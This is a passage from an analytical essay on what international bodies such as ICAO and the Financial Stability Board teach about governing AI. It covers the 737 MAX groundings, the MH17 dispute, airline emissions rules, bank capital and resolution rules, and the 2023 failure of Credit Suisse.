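The regions with the weakest oversight also have the most accidents relative to traffic. Africa had 7.86 accidents per million flights in 2025 (Observer24's *Africa leads global aviation accident rates in 2025*), against 1.68 in North America (AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks*). But Africa's rate is based on seven accidents, and a poor country may have older aircraft and badly equipped airports as well as a weak regulator, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these causes the accidents.

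ICAO's own attempt to measure the effect of its audits does not solve this problem. ICAO applied the lowest annual fatal accident rate from 1975 to 1999 to actual traffic after 1999, and showed that there were far fewer fatal accidents than that rate would predict. But this assumes that the rate would never have fallen any lower without the audits, even though aircraft, navigation equipment and pilot training all kept improving. ICAO acknowledges that technology and other measures contributed, but does not estimate how much the audits did.

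A better test would check whether accident rates fell faster in the countries ICAO audited first, after adjusting for income and fleet age. Even that would be difficult, because most countries have no fatal accidents in most years. ICAO's published evidence supports the more modest conclusion that national oversight has improved since the audits began and that the audits probably helped.

### Who judges the large markets

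Critics can fairly object that this system is lopsided. The United States and the EU assess other countries and can restrict their airlines' access, but a small country has no comparable leverage over American or European airlines. Mexico could not have retaliated without badly hurting its own tourism. The FAA's decisions also affect competition between foreign and American airlines, which gives outsiders a reason to doubt its motives even when its findings are sound.

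There are decent replies to this objection. The FAA applies ICAO's standards, which other governments helped to write, and it cannot fail a country merely for departing from American rules. American companies share the cost of a downgrade, as Delta did, which makes frivolous downgrades less likely. The United States also submits to ICAO audits. The Air Current reported that one found no significant safety concerns, while the FAA faced criticism at home over its oversight of Boeing.

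Small countries rely on those ICAO audits, but the programme is short of staff. According to ICAO's *Evolution of the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) Continuous Monitoring Approach* (2025), the programme has 114 auditors on its roster, is losing experienced staff to retirement and relies on experts lent by governments. ICAO is exploring the use of American and European inspection data to help decide which countries to audit first. This would save effort, but it would give the largest markets more influence over which countries ICAO examines.

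Large markets are examined too, but the penalties are unequal. If ICAO had found a serious concern at the FAA, few governments could have accepted the consequences of barring American airlines. A scheme to certify countries for AI would face the same imbalance.

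## What ICAO cannot settle: the Boeing 737 MAX, flight MH17 and airline emissions

Two years before the FAA downgraded Mexico, regulators in Asia, Europe and Australia grounded an American airliner, the Boeing 737 MAX, in decisions on which ICAO had no vote. The FAA was still telling them that the plane was safe to fly.

### The 737 MAX and the home regulator

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights, flight-control software called MCAS reacted to a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS so that the 737 MAX would handle like earlier 737s, and the FAA had agreed that Boeing could leave it out of the pilots' manuals.

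The aviation authority of the manufacturer's home country must approve a new airliner's design by issuing a type certificate. Other authorities may review the design, but they usually rely heavily on the first approval. Under ICAO's standards, the country of design must pass safety information to the countries where the aircraft are registered, which each decide whether their own aircraft may fly. So Ethiopia had the legal power to ground its 737 MAXs, but it depended on the FAA for most of what it knew about the design. The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees.

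After the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond if the nose kept pitching down. An internal FAA analysis that December, which came out at a congressional hearing a year later, estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, the FAA notified foreign authorities that the MAX was airworthy, and China grounded the aircraft the same day.

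| Authority | Grounded the MAX | Cleared it to return |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | December 2021 |
| Indonesia | 11 March 2019 | December 2021 |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | November 2020 |

Canada and the United States grounded the 737 MAX once satellite tracking data showed that the two flights had followed similar paths. China had been the first to ground the aircraft and was the last to clear it, and Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on it again until January 2023. China and the United States were in a trade dispute for much of this time, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay was caution and how much was politics. The decision to ground the aircraft in March 2019 looks sound whatever the motive.

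The FAA invited nine foreign authorities to join a review of how it had certified the MAX. In October 2019 the reviewers concluded that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it independently. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency then flew its own tests before it cleared the aircraft, and it has since examined other new American designs more closely, including the Boeing 777X. A second review is safer than trusting one regulator, but it gives up some of the savings that mutual recognition is supposed to provide, and most countries don't have the engineers to carry one out.

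ICAO's audits could not have filled the gap, because they check whether a country has a working certification system, not whether it judged a particular aircraft correctly. Countries that import AI models could end up in Ethiopia's position, since most frontier developers are based in the United States or China.

### Flight MH17 and the Council as a court

Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 was on its way from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur on 17 July 2014 when a surface-to-air missile brought it down over eastern Ukraine. All 298 people on board died, 80 of them children. Russia denies any involvement.

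Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention requires states to "refrain from resorting to the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight". ICAO's members agreed on it in 1984, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. Under Article 84, either state in a dispute over how the Convention applies may ask the ICAO Council to decide it if negotiation fails. Neither state may vote on the decision. The losing side has 60 days to appeal to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, or to an arbitral tribunal if both sides agree on one.

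Australia and the Netherlands formally blamed Russia in May 2018 and held talks with it until Russia withdrew in October 2020. They applied to the Council in March 2022. Russia argued that the Council had no jurisdiction, but the Council rejected that argument in 2023, a ruling the Australian Foreign Minister welcomed in *ICAO Council Decision on Jurisdiction in MH17 legal proceedings*. Russia stopped taking part in 2024, complaining of bias and of ICAO's refusal to run its own investigation, according to Kommersant's *МИД России*. The Council found against Russia on 12 May 2025, its first ruling on the merits of any dispute, and issued its reasons on 30 June.

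The Council ordered the three governments to negotiate in good faith on full reparations, according to EEAS's *Ukraine*, a July 2026 statement from the EU's diplomatic service. It did not set any compensation itself. Australia and the Netherlands wrote to Russia twice in August 2025 to ask for talks and received no reply. Russia appealed to the ICJ on 18 September, five days before the deadline the Dutch government had reported to the country's senate, the Eerste Kamer (2025).

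Under Article 86 of the Convention, an appeal suspends a Council decision unless the decision concerns whether an airline is complying with the Convention. Russia therefore has no duty to negotiate while its appeal is pending, and ICAO's members cannot treat it as in default and take away its vote in the Assembly. They could if Russia loses the appeal, but losing the vote would be a small penalty compared with paying reparations for 298 deaths and admitting responsibility.

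Russia's main legal argument relies on Article 89, which preserves states' "freedom of action" in case of war. Russia says the Convention therefore did not apply to the fighting in eastern Ukraine and the Council had no power to hear the case. It also disputes the standard of proof, the Council's handling of the evidence and the attribution of the attack to Russia, according to a summary by the American Society of International Law. The Council had read the war clause more narrowly, as protecting only military operations that comply with the laws of war.

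The legal scholar Pezzano (2026), in *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention*, argues that a state that starts a war illegally cannot use Article 89 to escape its obligations, because it would benefit from its own aggression. He admits the argument is hard to apply here. The UN General Assembly condemned the 2022 invasion as aggression, but no authoritative body has made the same finding about Russia's role in eastern Ukraine in 2014.

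Russia's foreign ministry also complained, in TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation*, that the Council is "a political structure" whose members are government representatives and not independent judges. This is true, and it is a weakness, because a government that votes on such a case has to think about its relations with both sides. But Russia accepted this arrangement when it joined the Convention, and the European Court of Human Rights, which is made up of independent judges, also held Russia responsible in July 2025.

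Russia filed its written case at the ICJ on 29 June 2026. Australia and the Netherlands will respond next, and oral hearings will follow. The Russian foreign ministry's legal director told RIA Novosti that he expects the hearings to be lengthy (*Россия будет добиваться отмены решения совета ИКАО по MH17*, 2026). In November 2026, when the victims' families had been waiting for more than twelve years, the ministry described the Council's decision as frozen and said the case had reached the merits, according to Prime's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026).

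Other disputes have moved no faster, partly because a government can appeal on jurisdiction before the Council considers what happened. Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020, killing 176 people. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom took Iran to the Council. According to Iran's later application to the court, it obtained extra time to prepare its defence, then challenged the Council's jurisdiction instead, three days before the new deadline (ICJ (2025)). The Council rejected the challenge, and Iran appealed to the court in April 2025. The court has since extended the time limits for the written arguments.

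Qatar complained to the Council in 2017, after Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had closed their airspace to its aircraft. Those four governments also challenged the Council's jurisdiction at the ICJ, which rejected their appeal in July 2020. The five states ended their dispute six months later, before the Council had considered the merits. A complaint is a poor way to get a quick remedy, but it can still be useful as pressure in a negotiation, and earlier ones often ended in a settlement.

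### Russia's position since 2022

Russia remains a member of ICAO, but the Assembly voted it off the Council in October 2022 and declined to restore it in September 2025. In November 2026 an extraordinary Assembly elected Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Turkey to four additional seats, according to RT's *Россия рассчитывает на повышение эффективности Совета ИКАО после расширения* (2026). The Council now has 40 members instead of 36, and it takes 27 votes to adopt a standard. Russia's foreign ministry said it hoped the larger Council would be more professional, and gave the MH17 decision as an example of what had gone wrong.

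Russia has also brought an Article 84 case, against 37 states that closed their airspace to its aircraft or imposed aviation sanctions after it invaded Ukraine. *Moscow's Diplomatic Moves in Montreal*, an article in *Air and Space Law*, suggests that Russia probably wants concessions on the sanctions, and that the case may test whether the Council can reach a decision at all. A decision needs a majority of all Council members, now 21 of 40, but parties to the case cannot vote. If 15 members were among the accused states, 21 of the other 25 would have to agree.

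### Airline emissions and the price of a compromise

The quarrel over emissions is about who should pay. In 2008 the European Union decided to include all flights to and from its territory in its emissions trading system. Companies in the system must hand in an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and the EU limits the number of allowances. An airline flying from San Francisco to Frankfurt would have needed allowances for the whole journey, including the parts over North America and the Atlantic.

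Other governments objected to the EU charging for emissions outside its airspace. The EU's highest court upheld the law in December 2011, but China forbade its airlines to take part without permission, and the US Congress authorized the American government to do the same. In November 2012 the EU "stopped the clock" by limiting the system to flights within Europe to give ICAO time to agree on a global measure.

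ICAO's Assembly agreed on one in 2016, the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA). As Jendrischik (2026), in *CORSIA*, explains, it makes airlines offset the growth in their emissions by buying credits. Each credit stands for a tonne of carbon dioxide that a project elsewhere has avoided or removed. The baseline is 85% of the 2019 level. Until 2032, an airline's obligation depends on how far the whole sector has exceeded the baseline:

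credits owed = airline's emissions × (sector emissions − baseline) ÷ sector emissions

Suppose that the flights covered emitted 100 million tonnes in a year, against a baseline of 85 million. The 15 million tonnes above the baseline are 15% of the sector's emissions, so each airline must offset 15% of its own. An airline that emitted 2 million tonnes must buy 300,000 credits. It owes them even if its own emissions have fallen. (A law firm's account in Mondaq's *European Commission Proposes To Extend EU ETS To International Flights Beyond Europe* dates the obligation from 2028. Airlines in fact owe credits for emissions from 2024 onwards, but they have until January 2028 to hand in the first batch.)

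CORSIA is much weaker than the European system. It does not cap emissions, so airlines can keep growing as long as they buy credits, and its effect on the climate depends on whether the projects behind the credits would have gone ahead anyway. It also covers only flights between two participating countries. Participation is voluntary until the end of 2026, and about 130 of ICAO's 193 members volunteered, including the United States and the EU countries but not China, India, Brazil or Russia.

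CORSIA becomes mandatory in January 2027 for states with a large share of international air traffic. The least developed countries and small island states remain exempt, according to Mondaq's *EU ETS Reforms*. Even states covered by the mandate can depart from its rules, because the rules are ICAO standards and a state can file a difference from them. The EU did so in 2018 to protect its own emissions trading system.

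EU law required the European Commission to judge by 1 July 2026 whether CORSIA had become strong enough, and to propose wider European charges if it had not. On 17 July the Commission proposed to extend the trading system from 2029 to flights that leave Europe for airports within 5,000 kilometres of Frankfurt. That area includes Turkey, Saudi Arabia and the main hubs of the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, India, Japan or Brazil, among them the countries that did most to defeat the original plan.

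Although airlines would not pay twice for the same emissions, ICAO, IATA and the American airlines' association oppose the extension because CORSIA was supposed to be the only such scheme for international flights. The Asia-Pacific airlines were glad that the Commission had not gone back to charging for the full length of every flight, but they feared a precedent for "fragmented, extraterritorial climate measures", according to TTR Weekly's *AAPA statement on emissions trading system* (2026). The European Parliament and the EU's governments still have to negotiate the final text. In October, IATA called on governments to reinforce CORSIA in *Ten Years on from CORSIA Agreement, Governments Must Strengthen the Global Framework* (2026).

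### Where the shared interest ends

Governments cooperate readily through ICAO when a common rule makes everyone better off, such as a rule on how aircraft report their position. That common interest was missing from the later stages of all three disputes. The FAA had its earlier approval of the MAX to defend. Russia would gain nothing from an honest answer about MH17. An effective carbon price would cost some countries' airlines far more than others', and a government that stayed out would still benefit from other countries' emissions cuts.

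Microsoft wants international AI governance to make national rules compatible and to manage severe dangers, such as the use of AI to speed up the development of biological weapons. ICAO's record is encouraging for making rules compatible but much less so for managing severe dangers, at least when a government is itself the suspect.

In ICAO's defence, it kept these disputes from spreading. Regulators that grounded the MAX went on accepting the FAA's certificates for other Boeing aircraft. ICAO adopted new safety standards while its Council was hearing the MH17 case, and Russia is challenging the Council's decision through the procedure the Convention provides. The EU suspended most of its emissions charges on foreign flights for more than a decade to let ICAO try to address airline emissions. If ICAO had tried to force a settlement of every dispute, it might have lost the members it needs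 for routine safety work.

I find this reply largely convincing, with one exception.

Safety cooperation with Russia did break down. In March 2022 Bermuda suspended the airworthiness certificates of hundreds of leased aircraft that Russian airlines had registered there, because sanctions had made it impossible to oversee them. Russia moved many of them onto its own register without the owners' consent. That June the ICAO Council called on Russia to stop this dual registration (AviTrader, *ICAO calls on Russian Federation to cease dual registration of its aircraft*, 2022). Russia was still contesting the resulting safety warning at the Assembly in 2025.

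## How the Financial Stability Board wrote rules for the largest banks

Unlike ICAO's members, the FSB's members have no treaty to help them settle disagreements. Yet between 2011 and 2015 they agreed on expensive new rules for the world's largest banks, and they have since put most of those rules into national law.

The 2008 crisis had shown why such rules might be necessary. When the American government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers go bankrupt that September, panic spread through markets around the world, and governments rescued other large banks with public money to avoid a repeat. A bank is "too big to fail" if its collapse would do so much damage that the government feels it has to save it. Creditors expect the rescue, so they charge the bank less interest and monitor its risks less closely, which lets it take more risks, a problem economists call moral hazard.

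### Who decides at the FSB

At their Pittsburgh summit in September 2009, G20 leaders called for better ways to resolve failing financial groups. In a resolution, public authorities manage a bank's failure in an orderly way, with losses falling on its shareholders and creditors. The FSB set up a steering group on resolution in 2010 and adopted principles for it in October 2011. That November, the G20 endorsed the principles at Cannes, and the FSB named the first global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), meaning banks whose failure could damage the world financial system.

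In 2013 the G20 leaders asked for a proposal, by the end of 2014, on how much loss the largest banks should be able to absorb. The FSB published a draft in November 2014 (FSB, 2014). It received 62 comment letters, according to its *Overview of the post-consultation revisions to the TLAC Principles and Term Sheet* (2015), and issued the final standard on 9 November 2015. The leaders set the topics and deadlines, and officials worked out the rest.

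The *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) makes the Plenary the FSB's only decision-making body and requires it to decide by consensus. Members send central bank governors, heads of regulatory agencies and deputy finance ministers, or sometimes their immediate deputies. A member's number of seats depends partly on the size of its economy and financial markets, but under the consensus rule a country with three seats has no more formal power to block a decision than a country with one.

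The Plenary has 59 representatives from 24 countries and territories and the European Union, and another 14 from international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. Four standing committees cover threats to the financial system, regulatory policy, implementation, and the budget. National officials chair all four. For example, Michelle Bowman, who is in charge of bank supervision at the US Federal Reserve, chairs the regulatory policy committee. The secretariat has only 40 people, most of them on loan from member authorities, according to the FSB.

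The FSB decides by consensus, so one determined member can hold up everyone else. ICAO's Council, by contrast, can adopt a standard by a two-thirds vote and bind governments that never reply. But FSB members also risk less by agreeing, since a government can accept a text in Basel and then do little to implement it at home, which makes consensus easier to reach but less valuable.

### The division of labour with the Basel Committee

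The Basel Committee writes the standards for bank capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses first. The committee is a member of the FSB and reports to it, but the FSB's Charter protects the committee's independence. The FSB is supposed to write standards itself only where no other body has responsibility, or where an issue cuts across several parts of finance.

The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, a chapter of its rulebook, sets out how the Committee and the FSB divide the work on the largest banks. The Committee mainly tries to make failure less likely, while the FSB mainly tries to limit the damage when a bank fails. The two jobs overlap. For example, the FSB consulted the Committee on its 2015 standard, and in October 2016 the Committee issued a companion rule on banks that invest in one another's loss-absorbing debt. Without a limit on those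 investments, one bank's failure could spread directly to the banks that had lent to it.

They also share the work of choosing the G-SIBs. The Committee calculates scores and makes recommendations, and the FSB and national authorities make the final decision after consulting the Committee.

### The yearly list and its scores

The Committee scores a sample made up of the 75 largest banks in the world, any others on the previous year's list, and any that national supervisors add. It looks at five categories, each worth 20% of the total:

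- size;
- cross-border activity;
- interconnectedness, which includes lending to and borrowing from other financial firms;
- substitutability, meaning how hard it would be to replace the bank in services such as payments;
- complexity, which includes its derivatives and the assets that are hardest to value.

Most categories contain several indicators. For each one, the Committee works out the bank's share of the sample's total and expresses it in basis points, or hundredths of a percent:

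indicator score = bank's amount ÷ total for the sample × 10,000

The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, a web page with the data behind the scores, gives total exposures of €112,282bn for the sample at the end of 2024. A bank with exposures of €3,370bn has about 3% of that, so it scores 300 for size. Suppose it also scores 200 for cross-border activity, 250 for interconnectedness, 700 for substitutability and 300 for complexity. The Committee caps substitutability at 500, because it found in 2013 that this category was counting for more than it had intended at banks that dominate payments, underwriting or the safekeeping of assets. The overall score is the average:

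(300 + 200 + 250 + 500 + 300) ÷ 5 = 310

A bank that scores 130 or more is a G-SIB. The Committee sorts G-SIBs into "buckets" 100 points wide, and banks in higher buckets must hold more capital. A score of 310 falls in the second bucket, which adds 1.5% of the bank's risk-weighted assets to its capital requirement. Without the cap, the bank would have scored 350 and the addition would have been 2%.

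Supervisors can override the formula only in exceptional cases. The Committee demands stronger arguments from a home supervisor who wants to lower its own bank's requirement than from one who wants to raise it. Foreign authorities need stronger arguments to raise the bank's requirement than to lower it. This is a sensible precaution, since a government might want to protect its own banks or burden their rivals.

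The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail, so a cautious bank can rank above a reckless one. It is also purely relative, so no score would change if every bank in the sample doubled in size. The sample's total exposures grew by 69% between the end of 2013 and the end of 2024, while the cut-off stayed at 130. Some of that growth reflects inflation, exchange rates and changes in the sample, but a bank that grew at the same rate as the total would have seen no rise in its size score. The list is therefore better at ranking banks than at showing whether the banking system has become more dangerous.

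The 2026 list has 29 banks, according to Gandel, in *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*. JPMorgan ranks highest, with an extra capital requirement of 2.5%, and the top bucket (3.5%) is empty. BNP Paribas moved up to 2% and has until January 2028 to comply. MUFG of Japan moved down to 1%, and such a reduction normally applies at once unless the national authorities delay it.

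Besides holding the extra capital, banks on the list must have enough total loss-absorbing capacity (TLAC), take part in planning for their own failure, and meet stricter expectations for risk management, according to the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025).

### How much loss a bank must be able to absorb

Total loss-absorbing capacity (TLAC) is the equity and debt that a global systemically important bank (G-SIB) must fund itself with so that its investors, not taxpayers, bear its losses. The minimum depends on the bank's risk-weighted assets and its leverage exposure. The first measure weights each asset by its risk, so a loan to a company usually counts for much more than a government bond of the same value. The second counts assets at roughly full value whatever their risk, and adds commitments that do not appear on the balance sheet.

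The FSB (2015) set the minimum at 16% of risk-weighted assets and 6% of leverage exposure from 2019, and raised both from January 2022:

minimum TLAC = the larger of 18% of risk-weighted assets and 6.75% of leverage exposure

For a bank with $1,000bn of risk-weighted assets and $3,000bn of leverage exposure, the first calculation gives $180bn and the second gives $202.5bn. The bank needs the larger amount. Under the 2019 ratios it would have needed $180bn. The leverage calculation gives the larger amount whenever risk-weighted assets are less than 37.5% of leverage exposure, as they are here. It protects against mistakes in the risk weights, such as those made before 2008, when banks and regulators treated many mortgage securities as safe.

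Suppose this bank meets the requirement with $120bn of equity and $82.5bn of long-term debt, and then loses $110bn. It has $10bn of equity left, which is far too little for a bank of its size. In what is called a bail-in, the authorities can cancel the old shares and convert $80bn of the debt into new ones, which raises equity to $90bn. The former lenders now own a bank that has lost much of its value, but depositors keep their money and the government has not put in any capital.

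This only works if the debt is still in place when losses occur, so the FSB (2015) wants TLAC to consist of long-term claims that investors cannot call in at short notice. TLAC must also rank below the bank's operating liabilities, so that the authorities can impose losses on investors without affecting the claims that keep the bank running. Banks have to disclose where their TLAC ranks, so investors know in advance when they would lose money.

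The FSB gave G-SIBs from emerging economies later deadlines, January 2025 for the first pair of ratios and January 2028 for the second. This matters mostly for China, whose bank ICBC ranks just below JPMorgan in the 2026 list. The FSB would have brought the dates forward if corporate debt markets in these economies had grown to 55% of their GDP within five years, because banks would then have had more investors to sell the debt to.

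The FSB published estimates of the costs and benefits with the final standard. It expected interest rates for the average borrower to rise by 2.2 to 3.2 basis points, or $22 to $32 a year on a loan of $100,000. It estimated that the rule would cost the economy 2 to 2.8 basis points of GDP a year and, even on its most conservative assumptions, bring benefits of 15 to 20 basis points or more. The benefits would still exceed the costs if these estimates were wrong by a fairly large margin. But the FSB and its partner institutions were assessing their own proposal, and most of the estimated benefit comes from preventing crises. Nobody can observe how many crises the rule prevents or what they would have cost.

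Several members have gone beyond the standard. The EU, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom can set loss-absorbing requirements for any bank whose failure would be serious, and Canada, Mexico and Switzerland apply them to banks that matter to the national economy, according to the FSB's *The importance of resolution planning and loss absorbing capacity* (2024).

### The Key Attributes

Loss-absorbing debt is of little use unless an authority has the legal power to convert it. Ordinary bankruptcy is too slow for a large bank, because a court may take years to settle claims and the bank's customers need to make payments the next morning.

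The FSB's *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions* (2011) sets out twelve features that every country's system for handling failing financial firms should have. They cover which firms the system applies to, which authority is in charge, how a failing firm gets funding, and how authorities plan ahead. According to the FSB (2024), the aim is to resolve a firm without exposing taxpayers to its losses while keeping its vital services going. The FSB added guidance for insurers and other types of firm in 2014 and 2024, but it has kept the twelve features general enough to leave unchanged for fifteen years, whereas ICAO constantly amends its standards.

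Each G-SIB has a crisis management group, in which regulators from its home country meet those from other countries where it does important business. Every two years the group discusses obstacles to resolving the bank. The FSB's *2025 Resolution Report* (2026) describes the tenth round of these assessments, which covered 29 banks. The groups were broadly satisfied with the amount of TLAC but less so with preparations for cross-border bail-ins.

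The home authority assesses its own bank and reports the result, so the check depends on that authority's candour and on the questions foreign regulators ask. ICAO, by contrast, sends outside auditors. But the foreign regulators have a financial stake in the assessment, because a badly planned resolution could damage their own banking systems.

### Why regulators adopt rules that bind nobody

Members act on standards that do not bind them partly because of the G20's support. A central bank governor asking a reluctant parliament for new powers can point out that the head of government has already endorsed the reform, and the FSB reports to G20 leaders on progress on each reform. Peer review, an obligation of membership according to the FSB's *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms*, gives members another reason not to fall behind.

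Some members also have the legal power to act alone. The Federal Reserve proposed its own TLAC rule on 30 October 2015, ten days before the FSB finished the international one, as Gibson Dunn's *Resolution Triumphs* (2015) describes. The American proposal required more long-term debt than the FSB did and put new limits on what the banks' parent companies could do. In a case like this, the FSB standard partly recorded what a powerful member already intended to do, so the FSB probably had more influence on members that had no plans of their own.

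The European Union turned the Basel scoring method into binding law. Regulation 1222/2014, as published on Eurlexa, requires the European Banking Authority to choose a sample of banks each year, taking the Basel Committee's sample into account. Regulators usually need legislation to resolve a failing bank, because cancelling shares and writing down debt interferes with property rights. A network of AI regulators would be in a weaker position than the FSB if its members did not already have legal powers over developers.

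Markets add some pressure. Large banks publish the figures behind their scores, and investors can see which ones have thin capital. But market pressure helps much less with resolution, because creditors who expect a government rescue have no reason to campaign for a law that would make them pay instead. Foreign regulators have more direct leverage, because they can impose capital requirements on a bank's subsidiaries in their own territory.

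Regulators also feared that requiring their own banks to issue expensive loss-absorbing debt would put those banks at a disadvantage to foreign rivals without the same requirement. That fear encouraged a joint agreement, but it can also undo one, because when one government delays, others have a reason to delay too. In October 2025 Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, told G20 ministers of rising concern that momentum for reform might be weakening.

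### The countries without a seat

The FSB intends its Key Attributes for all jurisdictions, but most of the world's governments had no part in adopting them. South Africa is the FSB's only member from sub-Saharan Africa. The Plenary decides who may join, so a new government needs the consent of existing members. At ICAO, by comparison, every member can vote in the Assembly and register its disapproval of a new standard.

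The banks on the G-SIB list have their headquarters in member countries, so the members are mainly regulating their own banks. This partly justifies the board's limited membership, but those banks also operate in non-member countries. A subsidiary that makes up a tiny part of a global bank may be one of the largest lenders in a small country, whose government will have to deal with the consequences of whatever the home authorities decide in a crisis.

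The FSB brings members and non-members together in six regional consultative groups to discuss risks and its plans. The groups cover the Americas, Asia, the Commonwealth of Independent States, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa, and sub-Saharan Africa. Under its Charter, the FSB is to consult them when it develops standards, and to reach out to countries that belong to no group. Non-members may also join working groups, where they can influence a draft while experts are still writing it.

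The groups do not have a vote, however, and part of their job is to encourage countries in their regions to implement international policies. They let non-members express their views, but also help spread rules that non-members did not approve. The TLAC standard's treatment of emerging economies suggests that being a member helps a country more than being consulted. China was a member when the FSB agreed on later deadlines for emerging economies, and its banks have benefited from them.

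Small host countries complain specifically that they may be left out of the crisis management group for a bank they depend on. FSB guidance from 2015 asks home authorities to work with host authorities to identify such countries and arrange to share information with them. The 2025 report found that this worked well where authorities had the arrangements and confidentiality agreements in place before a crisis. Some groups have admitted additional countries as observers, but few have used the larger "extended groups" that the guidance also allows. Regulators speak less freely in front of a larger audience, and a leak that a bank is in trouble could start the run they are trying to prevent.

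## Did the bank rules work? Credit Suisse in 2023 and uneven adoption

By 2021 the largest banks held much more capital than before the 2008 crisis, but too few banks had gone through a resolution to show from experience whether the new rules worked. An FSB working group led by Claudia Buch, then vice-president of Germany's central bank, evaluated the extra capital and TLAC requirements, the tighter supervision and the new resolution regimes. It published a draft for comment, *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms*, in 2020 and finished the evaluation the following spring. The FSB concluded in the final version that the reforms had reduced moral hazard and systemic risk "without material side-effects" and had benefited society on balance.

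The FSB acknowledged that its evidence on resolution was indirect. It looked at how far countries had adopted the reforms, which obstacles remained, and what investors seemed to believe about their losses if a bank failed. To measure adoption, it built an index of whether countries had resolution regimes, policies that make banks easier to resolve, and arrangements for allocating losses. The home countries of the G-SIBs had made significant progress, while several other FSB members still had reforms to complete. The index could not show whether a government would be willing to use these laws and policies.

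Investors' beliefs are better evidence on that point, but they are hard to read from bond prices. In simplified form, an investor in a bank's debt expects to lose:

expected yearly loss = chance of failure × chance of no rescue × share of the investment lost

Suppose investors think a bank has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If it fails, they see a 20% chance that the government will let them take losses, in which case they would lose half their money. They expect to lose 0.1% a year and want at least that much extra interest. If reform raises the chance of taking losses to 60%, but extra capital cuts the chance of failure to 0.25%, the expected loss falls to 0.075%. The bank now borrows more cheaply even though investors are much less confident of a rescue. Anyone who uses borrowing costs to infer whether investors expect a rescue therefore has to estimate separately how safe the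 bank is, and any error in that estimate distorts the answer.

The FSB took some reassurance from the pandemic, because banks entered it in better shape than they had entered the 2008 crisis and kept lending. But governments and central banks were supporting the banks' borrowers at the same time, so only the failure of a very large bank would really test the rules.

### Two runs on Credit Suisse

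Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, had been in difficulty for years. In mid-2022 it appointed a new chief executive and began to reorganize its business, but rating agencies still downgraded it. That October, as rumours of insolvency spread on social media, customers withdrew as much as CHF 12bn to 15bn a day, according to the FSB's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023). The bank could pay them without help from the central bank because at the end of September it had CHF 230bn in cash and assets it could sell easily, 80% more than the rules required.

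The second run on Credit Suisse came in March 2023, days after Silicon Valley Bank failed in California. Credit Suisse had delayed its annual accounts, and a large shareholder ruled out increasing its stake. Withdrawals surged on Wednesday 15 March. That evening the Swiss National Bank and FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, said that Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements. By Sunday FINMA considered the bank no longer viable because it was running out of cash to pay withdrawals, even though its capital ratios were still above the minimum.

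SVB was not a G-SIB; it had $209bn of assets and served mainly the venture capital industry. On 8 March it announced a loss of about $1.8bn on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew more than $40bn by the end of the next day and were set to withdraw another $100bn. The American authorities protected even deposits above the insurance limit because they feared runs on other banks. The FSB attributes this danger less to SVB's size than to the similarity between its business and that of other banks, which the G-SIB score does not measure.

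### The resolution plan and the merger

FINMA had been preparing for Credit Suisse's failure with the bank's crisis management group since the summer of 2022. It brought in the SEC, the American securities regulator, because American investors held much of the debt that FINMA might convert into shares. It valued the bank twice, in November and March, and sent near-final documents to the foreign regulators on the morning of Saturday 18 March.

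Under the plan, FINMA would have cancelled the bank's shares, converted more than CHF 50bn of loss-absorbing debt into new shares and replaced the management. Credit Suisse would have reopened on Monday with core capital of about 44% of its risk-weighted assets, several times what regulators normally require. FINMA knew of no small savers who held the debt, which removed one political obstacle to a bail-in.

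On Sunday the Swiss authorities instead chose a merger with UBS, the country's largest bank. The government issued an emergency decree so that neither bank's shareholders could vote on the deal.

| | Prepared resolution | Merger with UBS |
|---|---|---|
| Credit Suisse shareholders | Lose everything | Receive UBS shares worth CHF 3bn |
| Holders of AT1 bonds | Lose everything | Lose everything |
| Holders of other loss-absorbing debt | Become shareholders of the rescued bank | Keep their bonds |
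| Central bank lending | CHF 100bn, with a government guarantee | Two facilities of up to CHF 100bn each, one with a government guarantee |
| Public cover for losses | None planned | Up to CHF 9bn, after UBS had lost the first CHF 5bn |

Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds count towards a bank's capital because their terms allow the bank to write them off in a crisis. According to the FSB, Credit Suisse's AT1 contracts required a full write-down once the government gave support. FINMA ordered the bank to write down the bonds, which had a face value of about CHF 16bn but a market value of only about CHF 5bn the Friday before.

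Holders of Credit Suisse's Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds lost their entire investment while shareholders received CHF 3bn, even though shareholders usually take losses before bondholders. The Bank of England and authorities in Hong Kong and the EU had to reassure investors in other banks' AT1 bonds.

Swiss taxpayers carried the risk of Credit Suisse's losses for almost five months but did not end up paying for them. The bank repaid its government-backed loans by the end of May, and UBS gave up the loss guarantee in August.

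### Whether the framework failed

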